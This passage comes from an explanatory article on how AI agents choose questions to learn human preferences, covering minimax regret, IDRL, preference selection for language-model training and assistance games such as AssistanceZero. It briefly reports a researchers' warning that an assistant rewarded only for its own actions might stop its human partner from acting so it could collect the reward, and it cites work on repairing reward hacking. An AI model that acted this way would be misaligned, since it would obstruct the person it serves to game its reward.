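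People find a standard gamble hardest, and make the most mistakes, when they value the two options almost equally. On average, p in the first question was 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, so that question should be fairly easy. By the third question, the average distance was 0.13. Because the method treats every answer as correct, it is most vulnerable to mistakes in its later questions.

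### Questions that are useful only together

Chajewska and colleagues value each question as though it were the last, because considering every possible later question is intractable. This one-step lookahead can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose a diving trip would be £100 better than a beach trip for a user who likes both boats and cold water, and £120 worse for any other user. The agent thinks its user has a one-half chance of liking each, independently, so without asking it books the beach trip. Even if it asked only about boats and learned that she likes them, the diving trip would still be £10 worse on average, and it would still book the beach trip. The same is true of cold water, so each question alone is worth nothing. But there is a one-in-four chance that she likes both, and an agent that asked about both would then gain her £100, so the two questions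 together are worth £25 on average.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a larger example, in which six outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. The agent doesn't know which two. For each neighbouring pair, it has a decision that leads to one or the other with equal probability. It also has a safe decision worth about 0.75.

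A single answer can at best narrow the six possible pairs to two. The best gamble is then worth about 0.725, less than the 0.75 from the safe decision, so one-step lookahead gives every question a value of zero. An agent that relies on it asks nothing and takes the safe decision. But two or three well-chosen questions, if she answers them correctly, always identify the pair and let the agent choose a decision worth 0.95.

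Boutilier solves the problem by planning the whole series of questions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the current state and has only a belief about it. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question, which has a cost and changes only its belief, or it can make a final decision, which ends the process. If P is the current belief and P_r is the belief after answer r, the value of P is

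V(P) = max{ EU(best decision under P), max over questions q of [γ Σᵣ Pr(r) V(P_r) − cost(q)] }

EU is expected utility, and γ is the discount factor. Because V appears on the right as well, the value of a question includes the value of any useful follow-up questions the agent might ask. The agent stops asking when the first term is larger, so it needs no separate threshold. The probabilities Pr(r) can include the chance that the user answers wrongly.

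This solution requires a lot of computation. The agent would need V for every possible belief over a continuous range of utility functions, and even simple POMDPs are often intractable to solve exactly. Boutilier therefore approximated V. For a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, most of the computation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The agent could do this in advance and then needed only a few hundredths of a second to choose each question. But the approximation was crude, and the agent often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

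One-step lookahead is easier to extend to a robot that acts over many steps. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, point out that a risk-neutral agent that can ask no more questions does best by planning as if every reward equalled its average under the agent's belief. The agent can therefore value a question by planning once with its current average rewards and once for each possible answer, using the average rewards it would have after that answer.

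### Making the calculation fast enough

Even one-step lookahead is slow when there are many possible questions. A film recommender with 1,682 films can ask a user to compare the two films in any of about 1.4 million pairs. To value one of these questions, it has to find the best recommendation after each possible answer, which means considering all the films again. In tests by Vendrov and colleagues, searching every pair took more than a day.

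Vendrov and colleagues avoid the search by describing each item as a list of numbers and letting those numbers vary continuously. The computer starts with two imaginary films and adjusts them gradually, in the direction that most increases the question's value. The user cannot choose between imaginary films, so the computer then replaces them with real ones. For each possible answer, it finds the real film that it would recommend after that answer, and it asks the user to choose between those films. An earlier theorem by Viappiani and Boutilier shows that this replacement never lowers a question's value if the user always picks the film she prefers. Using the real film nearest to each imaginary one could instead produce two films that differ only in some unimportant respect.

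With a million books, 500 sampled user profiles and five books in each question, one version of the method took 1 second per question and another took 3.14 seconds. A simpler method, which builds the question by adding one book at a time, took 17.62 seconds. For the 1,682 films, the simpler method was by far the fastest, at a few hundredths of a second or less.

The new method did not always choose better questions. In a test with artificial items, it needed five questions to cut the average regret from 10.45 to 1, while the best rival method needed seven. With the films, it needed six questions to remove about nine-tenths of the regret. So did the search of every pair, which had reduced regret the most after two questions. The best rule needed only five, and it simply asked about the favourite films of two randomly sampled users. Vendrov and colleagues say the search of every pair lost its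 early lead because it looks only one question ahead. All the users in these tests were simulated.

### Asking without trustworthy probabilities

These calculations all depend on the agent's starting probabilities. Suppose that in the flight example it gave £20 a probability of 0.9, and £60 and £200 a probability of 0.05 each. The flight with a stop would then be £49 better on average, and the answer to the question about £80 would be worth only £6. An agent that valued the user's time at £10 per question would ask if it thought the three values equally likely, but not if it used these probabilities. Unless it has a good reason to prefer one set of probabilities to the other, its decision about whether to ask is arbitrary.

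Minimax regret does without probabilities and needs only the feasible set. Let G_r(f) be the return of policy f if the user's reward function is r. Three definitions build on one another:

- The pairwise regret of f against g is the most by which g could turn out better: PR(f, g) = max over feasible r of [G_r(g) − G_r(f)].
- The maximum regret of f is its pairwise regret against the worst rival: MR(f) = max over g of PR(f, g).
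- Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves: MMR = min over f of MR(f).

For a single booking in the flight example, minimax regret is £60, the same as Lazzati and Metelli's uninformativeness, and the agent books the nonstop flight. It would book that flight even if £20 were by far the most likely value.

The agent can judge a question by the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer. The question about £80 leaves zero after either answer. The question about £40 leaves zero after a no and £20 after a yes. The question about the hotel room leaves £60. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* compares several procedures for choosing standard gambles to reduce minimax regret with as few questions as possible.

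An answer never increases minimax regret, because it can only remove reward functions from the feasible set, so every policy's worst case stays the same or improves. However, *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem, which says that agents with precise probabilities should always accept free information, does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide.

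### Reducing regret in a Markov decision process

Regan and Boutilier apply minimax regret to MDPs in which the agent knows the dynamics but only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state and action. They base their ways of choosing questions on a method for single decisions that Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues present in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*.

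The agent first looks for the minimax-regret policy, the one with the smallest maximum regret. It treats the search as a game against an adversary, who picks a reward function within the bounds and a rival policy to maximize the agent's regret. The agent keeps a short list of these pairs and finds the policy that does best against the list. It then works out the adversary's strongest reply to that policy. If the reply causes more regret than any pair on the list, the agent adds it and tries again. Otherwise, the current policy is the minimax-regret policy.

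The adversary must keep the same reward function throughout, so the agent cannot use the usual method of solving an MDP one step at a time. That method would let the adversary pick new rewards at every step, which would exaggerate the regret.

If the maximum regret is still too high, the agent asks a bound query of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b lies halfway between the two bounds. Either answer halves the interval. The agent can present the query as a standard gamble. Regan and Boutilier compare two strategies for choosing the state and action to ask about:

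- "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest interval.
- "Current solution" multiplies the width of each interval by how often the minimax-regret policy f or the adversary's policy g takes that action in that state, using the larger of the two frequencies. It picks the reward with the highest product.

Suppose the reward for polishing the silver could be from 0 to 100, but the silver is in a locked cupboard and no policy can reach it. The reward for wiping the table is between 0 and 10, and f wipes it at a frequency of 1.81. The reward for sweeping is between 0 and 15, and g sweeps at a frequency of 0.9. Under "Halve largest gap", the agent asks about the silver. "Current solution" gives the silver a score of 0, wiping 18.1 and sweeping 13.5. Under that strategy, the agent therefore asks whether a wipe is worth at least 5.

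"Current solution" can still waste questions, because its scores depend on how often each policy collects a reward, not on how much that frequency differs between policies. In the food-gathering example, if the intervals for the cherry, the apple and the corn are equally wide, the cherry scores highest, with a frequency of 0.9 against at most 0.729 for the others. But the cherry's reward cancels out when the two good routes are compared, so asking about it could not help the robot choose between them.

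Regan and Boutilier tested both strategies on 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With "current solution", minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The agent had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, and needed the remaining questions to prove that the policy was nearly optimal.

"Halve largest gap" reduced regret more slowly, although it learned much more about the rewards. By the end, it had cut the total width of the intervals to 15.6% of its original value, compared with 67.8% for "current solution". "Current solution" asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few of them.

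### The comparison with maximin

Most earlier work on MDPs with uncertain parameters used maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest possible return is highest. Regan and Boutilier consider this too conservative. Maximin judges a policy by the reward function under which it does worst, even if no other policy would do better there.

In the flight example, maximin's choice also depends on what counts as zero. If the flight with a stop counts as zero, its worst result is £0 and the nonstop flight's is −£60, so maximin picks the flight with a stop. If the extra fare and the discomfort of stopping both count as costs, the nonstop flight always costs £80 and the flight with a stop may cost £200, so maximin picks the nonstop flight. The regrets are the same either way, because regret compares the two flights at the same valuation.

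Regan and Boutilier combined each criterion with both questioning strategies. The minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret, which is the loss under the simulated user's actual reward function. After the first few questions, minimax regret with "current solution" also did better than maximin on maximin's own measure, because its questions concerned the rewards that mattered most. In the server-allocation problem, questions guided by the maximin policy covered just over 68% of state-action pairs, compared with 12% for minimax regret.

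Maximin takes much less computation than minimax regret. Finding the adversary's strongest reply in the regret game requires a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, and the time needed to solve it exactly grows faster than the number of states, so Regan and Boutilier could solve only small problems exactly. They therefore used an approximation that lets the adversary mix actions. Each calculation in the server problem then took less than three seconds, and on random problems the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. But the approximation can miss the adversary's strongest reply and so underestimate the regret. An agent that relies on it loses the strict guarantee and may stop asking too early.

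### Expected value or worst case

An agent that maximises expected value must measure the burden of asking a question in the same units as the benefit. It also needs reliable starting probabilities for the person's preferences, which it may lack if the person has unusual tastes. An agent that minimises maximum regret needs only bounds that contain the person's true preferences, but it can't allow for mistaken answers as simply as an agent that maximises expected value can.

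They also stop at different points. The first stops when no question, or no series of questions if it looks that far ahead, is worth the burden on the user. The second stops when its maximum regret falls below a threshold that someone has to choose. It may keep asking after it has found a good policy, as in the random MDPs, because it can't yet guarantee that the policy is good. Those extra questions may be well worth asking if they take users little time and mistakes would be serious.

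Wrong probabilities can make the first agent ask too few questions. If it gives the £200 value a probability of 0.05 and asks nothing, it books the flight with a stop and costs a user with that value £120. The second agent can give too much weight to remote possibilities. Suppose again that one user in a thousand has a medical condition that makes avoiding the stop worth £50,000, while the other 999 value it at £20. If the second agent cannot ask, it books the nonstop flight for everyone, because the flight with a stop has a maximum regret of £49,920. This costs the 999 users £59,940 in total. If the first agent's probabilities are right, it books the flight with a stop for everyone, which costs the one user £49,920.

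If asking imposes little burden, both agents ask about the condition and avoid either loss. Otherwise, the second agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether its designer included £50,000 in the feasible set. A designer who leaves out a value because it seems too unlikely is making a judgement about probability, even though the agent itself uses no probabilities.

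## Learning a reward function only where it separates good policies

Calculating a question's value exactly requires planning again for every possible answer, which is far too slow if a robot needs hours of simulated practice to learn a single policy. Designers therefore often use a faster form of active reward learning. The agent trains a reward model, a function that predicts the reward of any state, and asks the questions that should make the model more accurate overall. Some of those questions concern states that no good policy visits, or that every good policy visits equally often, so the answers do not help the agent decide how to act.

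*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) gives an example with a simulated car on a three-lane road. Four weights represent the passenger's preferences about the car's heading, lane position, speed and distance from another vehicle. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 sets of weights at random and measured how far each set was from the passenger's true weights, and how much worse the resulting path was when scored with the true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights lead to the same driving. Questions that distinguish between such weights make the model of the passenger's preferences more accurate without changing how the car drives.

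### How Information Directed Reward Learning picks a question

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues illustrate with the food-gathering robot, concentrates on the differences between good policies. It starts with a belief over rewards and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the belief, so that likelier ones come up more often.
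2. Compute an approximately best policy for each of them. These plausibly optimal policies are the candidates.
3. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. Ask the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference, and update the belief.

When the questions run out, the agent computes the best policy for its average estimate of the rewards.

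In the food-gathering example, the returns of the two candidates differ by 0.729 × (r(apple) − r(corn)), because both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear. If the robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent normal distributions, each with a variance of 100, the difference in return has a variance of 0.729² × 200, or about 106. An exact rating of the apple halves this to 53, and an exact rating of the corn removes the rest. Ratings of the cherry and the pear would leave it at 106. With normal distributions, the most informative question in step 4 is the one that leaves the smallest variance, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn.

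Step 4 measures information about the difference between the two returns rather than about the returns themselves, because a rating of the cherry would help the robot predict both returns but not choose between them. Lindner and colleagues also considered measuring information about which policy is best, but the agent would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable in general.

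IDRL can still select questions of little value. Suppose a robot's estimate of how much better route A is than route B is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. For A over route C, the estimate is also normal, but the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 5. B has about a 2% chance of being better than A, so it will occasionally be among the candidates. When it is, the most uncertain pair includes B. But learning exactly how A compares with B would improve the robot's choice between those two routes by less than 0.1 on average, while learning exactly how A compares with C would improve its choice between A and C by about 2.

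### What it achieved, and what it cost

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers. In two of the tests, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. One robot was a swimmer and the other a four-legged "ant". A simulated expert rated short clips of movement according to how fast the robot was approaching the goal. Each method asked 20 questions and then trained a policy, with these results:

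| How the agent chose its questions | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to gain information about the reward did slightly worse than choosing them at random. Both approaches asked about the whole corridor from the beginning, when the robot could barely move. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting position, then about other parts of the corridor as the policy improved. Its policies were much better, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

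Lindner and colleagues designed the corridors because their reward model learned the standard tasks in the same simulator too easily. The corridors suited IDRL because much of what the agent could ask about was irrelevant at first. In the driving simulation, IDRL's advantage over information gain was small.

Lindner and colleagues also tried a version of IDRL with a neural-network reward model on eight standard movement tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons per task. On average it learned good policies faster than the other methods. It was clearly better on a hopping task, about equal on a walking task, and worse than asking random questions on HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs. They suspect that much of this variation came from the pool of available questions, which in this version included clips of the candidate policies. On the standard swimming task, IDRL did better without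 those clips.

IDRL asks fewer questions but needs a lot of computation, mostly to update the candidate policies. The corridor runs took about 40 hours with IDRL and only two or three with the other methods. IDRL averaged two hours per question, far too long for a person to wait between answers. Updating the candidates only once, at the start, cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, and the policies were still better than with random questions. A robot could do that update before its user starts answering. The neural-network version took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods, because it trained three extra policies. The extra computation may be worthwhile when each answer takes up a specialist's time, but hardly when the user can answer by tapping a screen.

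### Asking the user to compare two policies

Wilde and colleagues had proposed a more direct method the year before. Their robot also looks for two policies that might each be best, but then simply shows the user both paths and asks which is better. It chooses the two paths by their regret, which here means a ratio of costs. Let P be the best path if the user's weights are w_P, and Q the best path if they are w_Q. With c(P, w) for the cost of path P under weights w, the robot looks for the pair that maximises

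c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q) + c(Q, w_P) / c(P, w_P)

after multiplying this sum by the probabilities of w_P and w_Q. The first ratio shows how bad P would be if Q were right, and the second shows the reverse.

Suppose a factory robot can take a 10-second route through 5 metres of a busy aisle, or a 16-second detour that avoids the aisle. Its user might count each metre in the aisle as 0, 3 or 10 extra seconds, and the robot gives these values equal probability. The detour is best at both 3 and 10, so for that pair each ratio is 1 and the sum is 2, the lowest possible. For the pair 0 and 10, the best routes differ and the sum is 60/16 + 16/10 = 5.35. The robot therefore asks her to choose between the aisle and the detour. If she prefers the detour, the robot doesn't need to learn whether she counts a metre as 3 seconds or 10, because the detour is best either way.

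Wilde and colleagues compared this regret rule with one that picks the questions expected to reveal the most about the weights. In the driving simulation, both led to equally good paths after ten questions, although the regret rule gave less accurate estimates of the weights. They also simulated a robot crossing a space in which a user had marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. With the regret rule, nearly all trials produced the best path after five questions. With the information rule, the average path was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight questions, although the two rules' estimates of the weights were equally poor.

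The regret rule also tends to produce easier questions, because the two paths differ a lot in cost. The simulated passenger, who made more mistakes when two paths were close in cost, had an average 94% chance of answering correctly under the regret rule and 84% under the information rule. Wilde and colleagues did not test either rule on real users.

This method works only with comparisons of whole paths. In the food-gathering example, one comparison of the two routes would settle the choice, whereas a robot that can only ask for ratings needs two answers. But to compare two long policies, the user may have to watch both from beginning to end. IDRL can also choose among ratings and comparisons of single states or short clips.

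Expected policy divergence, which Christian Daniel and colleagues introduced in 2015, is an older criterion for choosing questions by their effect on the policy. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the agent asks the question it expects to change its current policy the most. This requires updating the policy for every possible answer, which took too much computation for the corridor tests. A large change to the policy may also leave its return almost the same. In small grid worlds, where Lindner and colleagues could run this method, IDRL found better policies than it did with a limited number of questions.

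### Asking about what the agent is doing now

Researchers had noticed that elaborate rules for choosing questions often did little better than random choice. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to asking about behaviour that has little to do with the agent's current policy. They trained a simulated agent to cross a square to a goal, using comparisons between short segments of its past movement. In one version, the agent picked segments at random from its stored experience, and in another it picked those on which several copies of its reward model disagreed most. Both methods typically selected segments showing places that the current policy was unlikely to visit. The answers could improve the reward model in those places without helping the agent take its next steps towards the goal.

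They remedy this by choosing segments at random from only the agent's most recent runs, usually the last ten. This needs a single reward model and no search for the best question, so it adds almost no computation. They also trained the agent more heavily on its recent experience and cut each compared segment into several shorter ones to get more training data. With the same number of questions, the combined method clearly outperformed two established methods on all six simulated movement tasks, and it also did well on three tasks with doors and drawers. Asking about recent behaviour helped by itself, but the full gain also required the change in training. A program that knew the true reward answered all the questions in these experiments.

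An agent that asks only about its current behaviour may never discover a better alternative. If the food-gathering robot always walks to the apple, it will ask about the apple and may never learn that its user much prefers corn. Hu and colleagues tested a related concern by drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from all of the agent's stored experience, and performance got worse. But that experience contains only what the agent has already done, so the test does not show what would happen if the agent asked about policies it had never tried. IDRL can ask about such policies because it computes candidate policies from possible rewards rather than past behaviour.

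### Learning how far the policy is from the best one

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould et al., 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that learns from demonstrations. The agent chooses a starting state, and a human expert shows what to do from there. An earlier method chose the starting states from which the expert's actions would be hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show how this can fail in a grid world with a "jail" that nobody can leave. Every action in the jail is equally useless, so the expert acts at random and remains unpredictable however often the agent watches. An agent using the earlier method can therefore keep asking for demonstrations from the jail without learning anything from them.

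Their own method, PAC-EIG, requests the demonstration that is expected to reveal most about the mistakes in the agent's current policy. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state and every alternative action, the agent considers three possibilities: its current choice is at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. If ε is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, because losing 0.1 at every step adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The agent seeks information about which possibility is true, so once it knows that its choice is better, it gains nothing from learning by how much. This partly fixes the weakness in IDRL, which can keep asking about a large difference after its direction is almost certain.

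Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee, even if the expert makes mistakes. They assume that the agent knows how the environment behaves and how error-prone the expert is. They tested the method only in grid worlds. The basic version treats a mistake in a rarely visited state as seriously as one in a state that is often visited. This makes the policy reliable from any starting point, but it can use up demonstrations on states that hardly affect the average return.

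Other recent work tries to avoid the computationally demanding search for the best question. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a designer's reward function, which may contain mistakes. The agent asks a person to compare the best policy under the current reward function with a fixed reference policy, and uses the answers to correct the reward function. The paper proves that this can keep total regret within a constant factor of the regret from always finding the most uncertain pair of policies and asking about it. The proof requires that either policy could still be optimal, and that the uncertainty about how they compare is close to the largest for any pair.

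*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) uses no reward model and instead chooses which rewards to reveal in existing data so that the agent can learn a better policy from them. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025), the agent maximises the sum of its expected return and the information it gains about the environment from human feedback. This rule is less selective than IDRL's because it counts information about the environment in general. For a given environment, the paper's upper limit on total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the limit on average regret per episode falls to a tenth after 100 times as many episodes.

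Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for a single environment and warn that its reward model may not generalise well to others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead chooses demonstrations so that the reward will transfer, but this requires computing an optimal policy for each set of dynamics.

### Training language models from preferences

A company that trains a chat assistant on human preferences also has to decide which answers people should compare. Some methods first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on them directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a similar division among the rules for choosing comparisons, some of which aim to improve the reward model and others the policy.

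In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) criticise rules that aim to reduce uncertainty in general. Suppose a model estimates that answer A is better than answer B by between 1 and 5 points, and that C differs from D by between −0.5 and 0.5. The range for A and B is four times as wide, but only C and D still need a comparison to show which is better. Zhao and Jun's methods therefore concentrate on pairs whose range includes zero. They report that, on real preference data, these methods needed fewer comparisons than existing methods.

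However, they want the reward model to rank every pair correctly, including the second- and third-best answers. An assistant that only had to pick the best of three finished answers would not need to rank the other two. But during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores whatever the language model currently writes, which may include none of the best answers, so the ranking of mediocre answers can affect what the language model learns.

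Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested whether the comparisons that produce a good reward model also produce a good assistant. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a selection rule picked two, and another language model judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues then used the same comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an assistant with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a benchmark for reward models and on the average of four benchmarks for assistants:

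| Rule for picking the two answers | Reward model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| One answer from a small model, one from a large model (DeltaQwen) | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Probably a large difference in quality, by random sampling (DRTS) | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Possibly a large difference in quality, by optimistic estimates (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |

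Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for assistants as noise. By that standard, picking the most uncertain comparisons gave a reward model no better than random choice did, and a clearly worse assistant. DeltaQwen gave the worst reward model of the five and the best assistant. But its lead came mostly from one benchmark, and it did much worse when they replaced DPO with two similar training methods.

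DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two new rules, did well on both measures. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they produced better assistants than random choice did with 60,000. This saved judgements but not computation, since all 30 models still had to write answers.

DRTS and DeltaUCB select pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality, while Zhao and Jun recommend pairs of nearly equal quality, because the methods have different aims. Zhao and Jun count how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, and the model is likely to misrank close pairs. Melikidze and colleagues argue that when the comparisons train the assistant directly, a clear difference between a good answer and a bad one gives a less noisy signal. None of these rules calculates which answers would change the final policy, which is the aim of IDRL.

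*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a mostly negative result. Four language models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained with DPO on comparisons between their own latest answers. The selection rule first chose the prompts on which a model was least certain what to write, and then the pairs of answers that it rated furthest apart. The rule did no better than random choice at producing answers that the judges preferred, even when the judges were much stronger models, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random choice. It did help to stabilise one of the weaker models. With random selection and one of the judges, some of that model's runs collapsed, and its score on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points on average. With the selection rule, its average score hardly changed.

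Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because the model's own latest answers are already relevant to what it needs to learn. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that choosing questions at random from recent behaviour improved their robots. When every available question concerns the current policy, a computationally demanding selection rule has less to improve. Oh and colleagues tested only one such rule, and they leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

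## Asking in the middle of the task

Most of the methods described so far finish asking before the agent starts to act for its user. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), said on the podcast TalkRL that such a system has two separate modules, one that works out what people want and one that tries to achieve it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both. Shah attributes the benefits of assistance to this integration, because the agent can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later. The distinction is about how a system behaves once it is running, and designers could use the same human feedback to train either kind.

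### Dinner before the user gets home

Suppose a kitchen robot starts a two-hour stew at five o'clock. Its user is at work until six and wants to eat at seven. She would like either beans or sausages in the stew, and the robot considers both equally likely. The right stew is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. Eating an hour late would cost her 3, a phone call at work 2, and a question at home 0.5. The robot could follow any of these plans:

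| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Guess | 7 |
| Phone her at work, then cook | 8 |
| Wait until six, ask her, then start cooking | 6.5 |
| Start on the vegetables and stock at five, ask her at six | 9.5 |

The last plan is best because she needs the vegetables and the stock whichever stew she wants. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't choose this plan.

The robot can also skip questions that turn out not to matter. If some of the carrots have gone soft, it may need to know whether she would still eat them. Suppose there are twenty such possible surprises, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening. Asking about all of them in advance would subtract 20 × 0.5 = 10 from the value she gets, as much as the right stew is worth. Asking only about the ones that happen would subtract 1 on average.

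Sometimes the robot doesn't have to ask, because it can also learn from what the user does. Suppose she comes home with a packet of sausages, and the robot becomes 95% sure that she wants them in the stew. Adding them without asking is worth 9.7 on average and asking first is worth 9.5, so the remaining doubt is too small to justify the question.

### Why the planning is harder

A plan that depends on later answers must specify what the agent will do after each one. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead to 1,024 situations, and the agent may also have to decide when to ask each question. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah's paper with showing that, if the person's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best policy amounts to solving a POMDP in which the person's goal is hidden. The agent therefore faces the same kind of problem as Boutilier's questioning agent, with physical actions added.

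The agent also needs a model of how the person will respond to its actions. If the model is wrong, the agent may wait for a hint that she never gives, or misread one that she gives.

### Helping to build an unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues tackled both difficulties in their Minecraft game. A person builds a house from a plan, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing one of ten kinds of block, including air. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although usually only a few are valid at any moment. When either player places or breaks a block, both receive a reward of 1 if the change brings the house closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the house further away.

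If a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Based on this immediate reward alone, the assistant should place the block only if p is above one half. Some work meets this standard early. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof, but it can't add the right decorations until it knows much more about the plan.

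Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by preventing the person from acting and then taking the same actions itself. The best version of PPO built 7.2% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

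AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block the plan has at each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses the network to try out sequences of actions. It samples the person's replies from the network's predictions and averages the reward over the possible plans. Each sampled reply updates the predicted plan, so the search accounts for what the assistant would have learned by then.

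This search takes a lot of computation, but the assistant needs it only during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off afterwards and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. A designer can therefore do most of the computation before anyone uses the assistant.

The assistant also needs a realistic partner to practise with. Real people had finished 42% of a house after five minutes. A simulated builder that simply pursued the goal had finished 97%, and one that imitated recordings of five people had finished only 17%. Combining imitation with planning gave 44%, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with that builder. They then compared it with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model:

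| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

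In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. On average, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke other wrong blocks.

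These results show that an assistant can learn from physical actions and start on the work it is reasonably sure about, even with an enormous number of possible goals. The game has no action for asking a question, so the results do not show whether the assistant can time its questions well. Mistakes are also easy to fix in this game, since either player can break a wrong block.

### Learning to understand each other over many rounds

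Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game that a person and an assistant play many times. In each round, the person has a preference that only she knows, and she takes one action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened in the game.

As in the paperclip example, the person's action both earns reward and serves as a signal, and at the start the two players have not agreed what each signal means. There are also too many pairs of policies to try. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, the person has 5^10 policies and the assistant has 5^5, or about 30 billion pairs.

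Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching all the pairs by using submodularity, the property that each addition to a set helps less as the set grows. An assistant's policy can be seen as a set of signals, each with one response. If the person already has a signal that gets her roughly what she wants, another one adds little. Efficient methods for such problems can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

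Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The bound on any remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. It takes only about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on how sequences of the human's actions translate into assistant policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

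The guarantee holds only if the person also follows an algorithm. She must compute a good pair of policies, follow her own policy from that pair, and change it only rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. Few real users would behave like this. Each round is also too short for the assistant to delay a question, so the result is more relevant to developing shared signals over many small tasks than to timing questions within a long one.

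### Deciding at each step whether to ask

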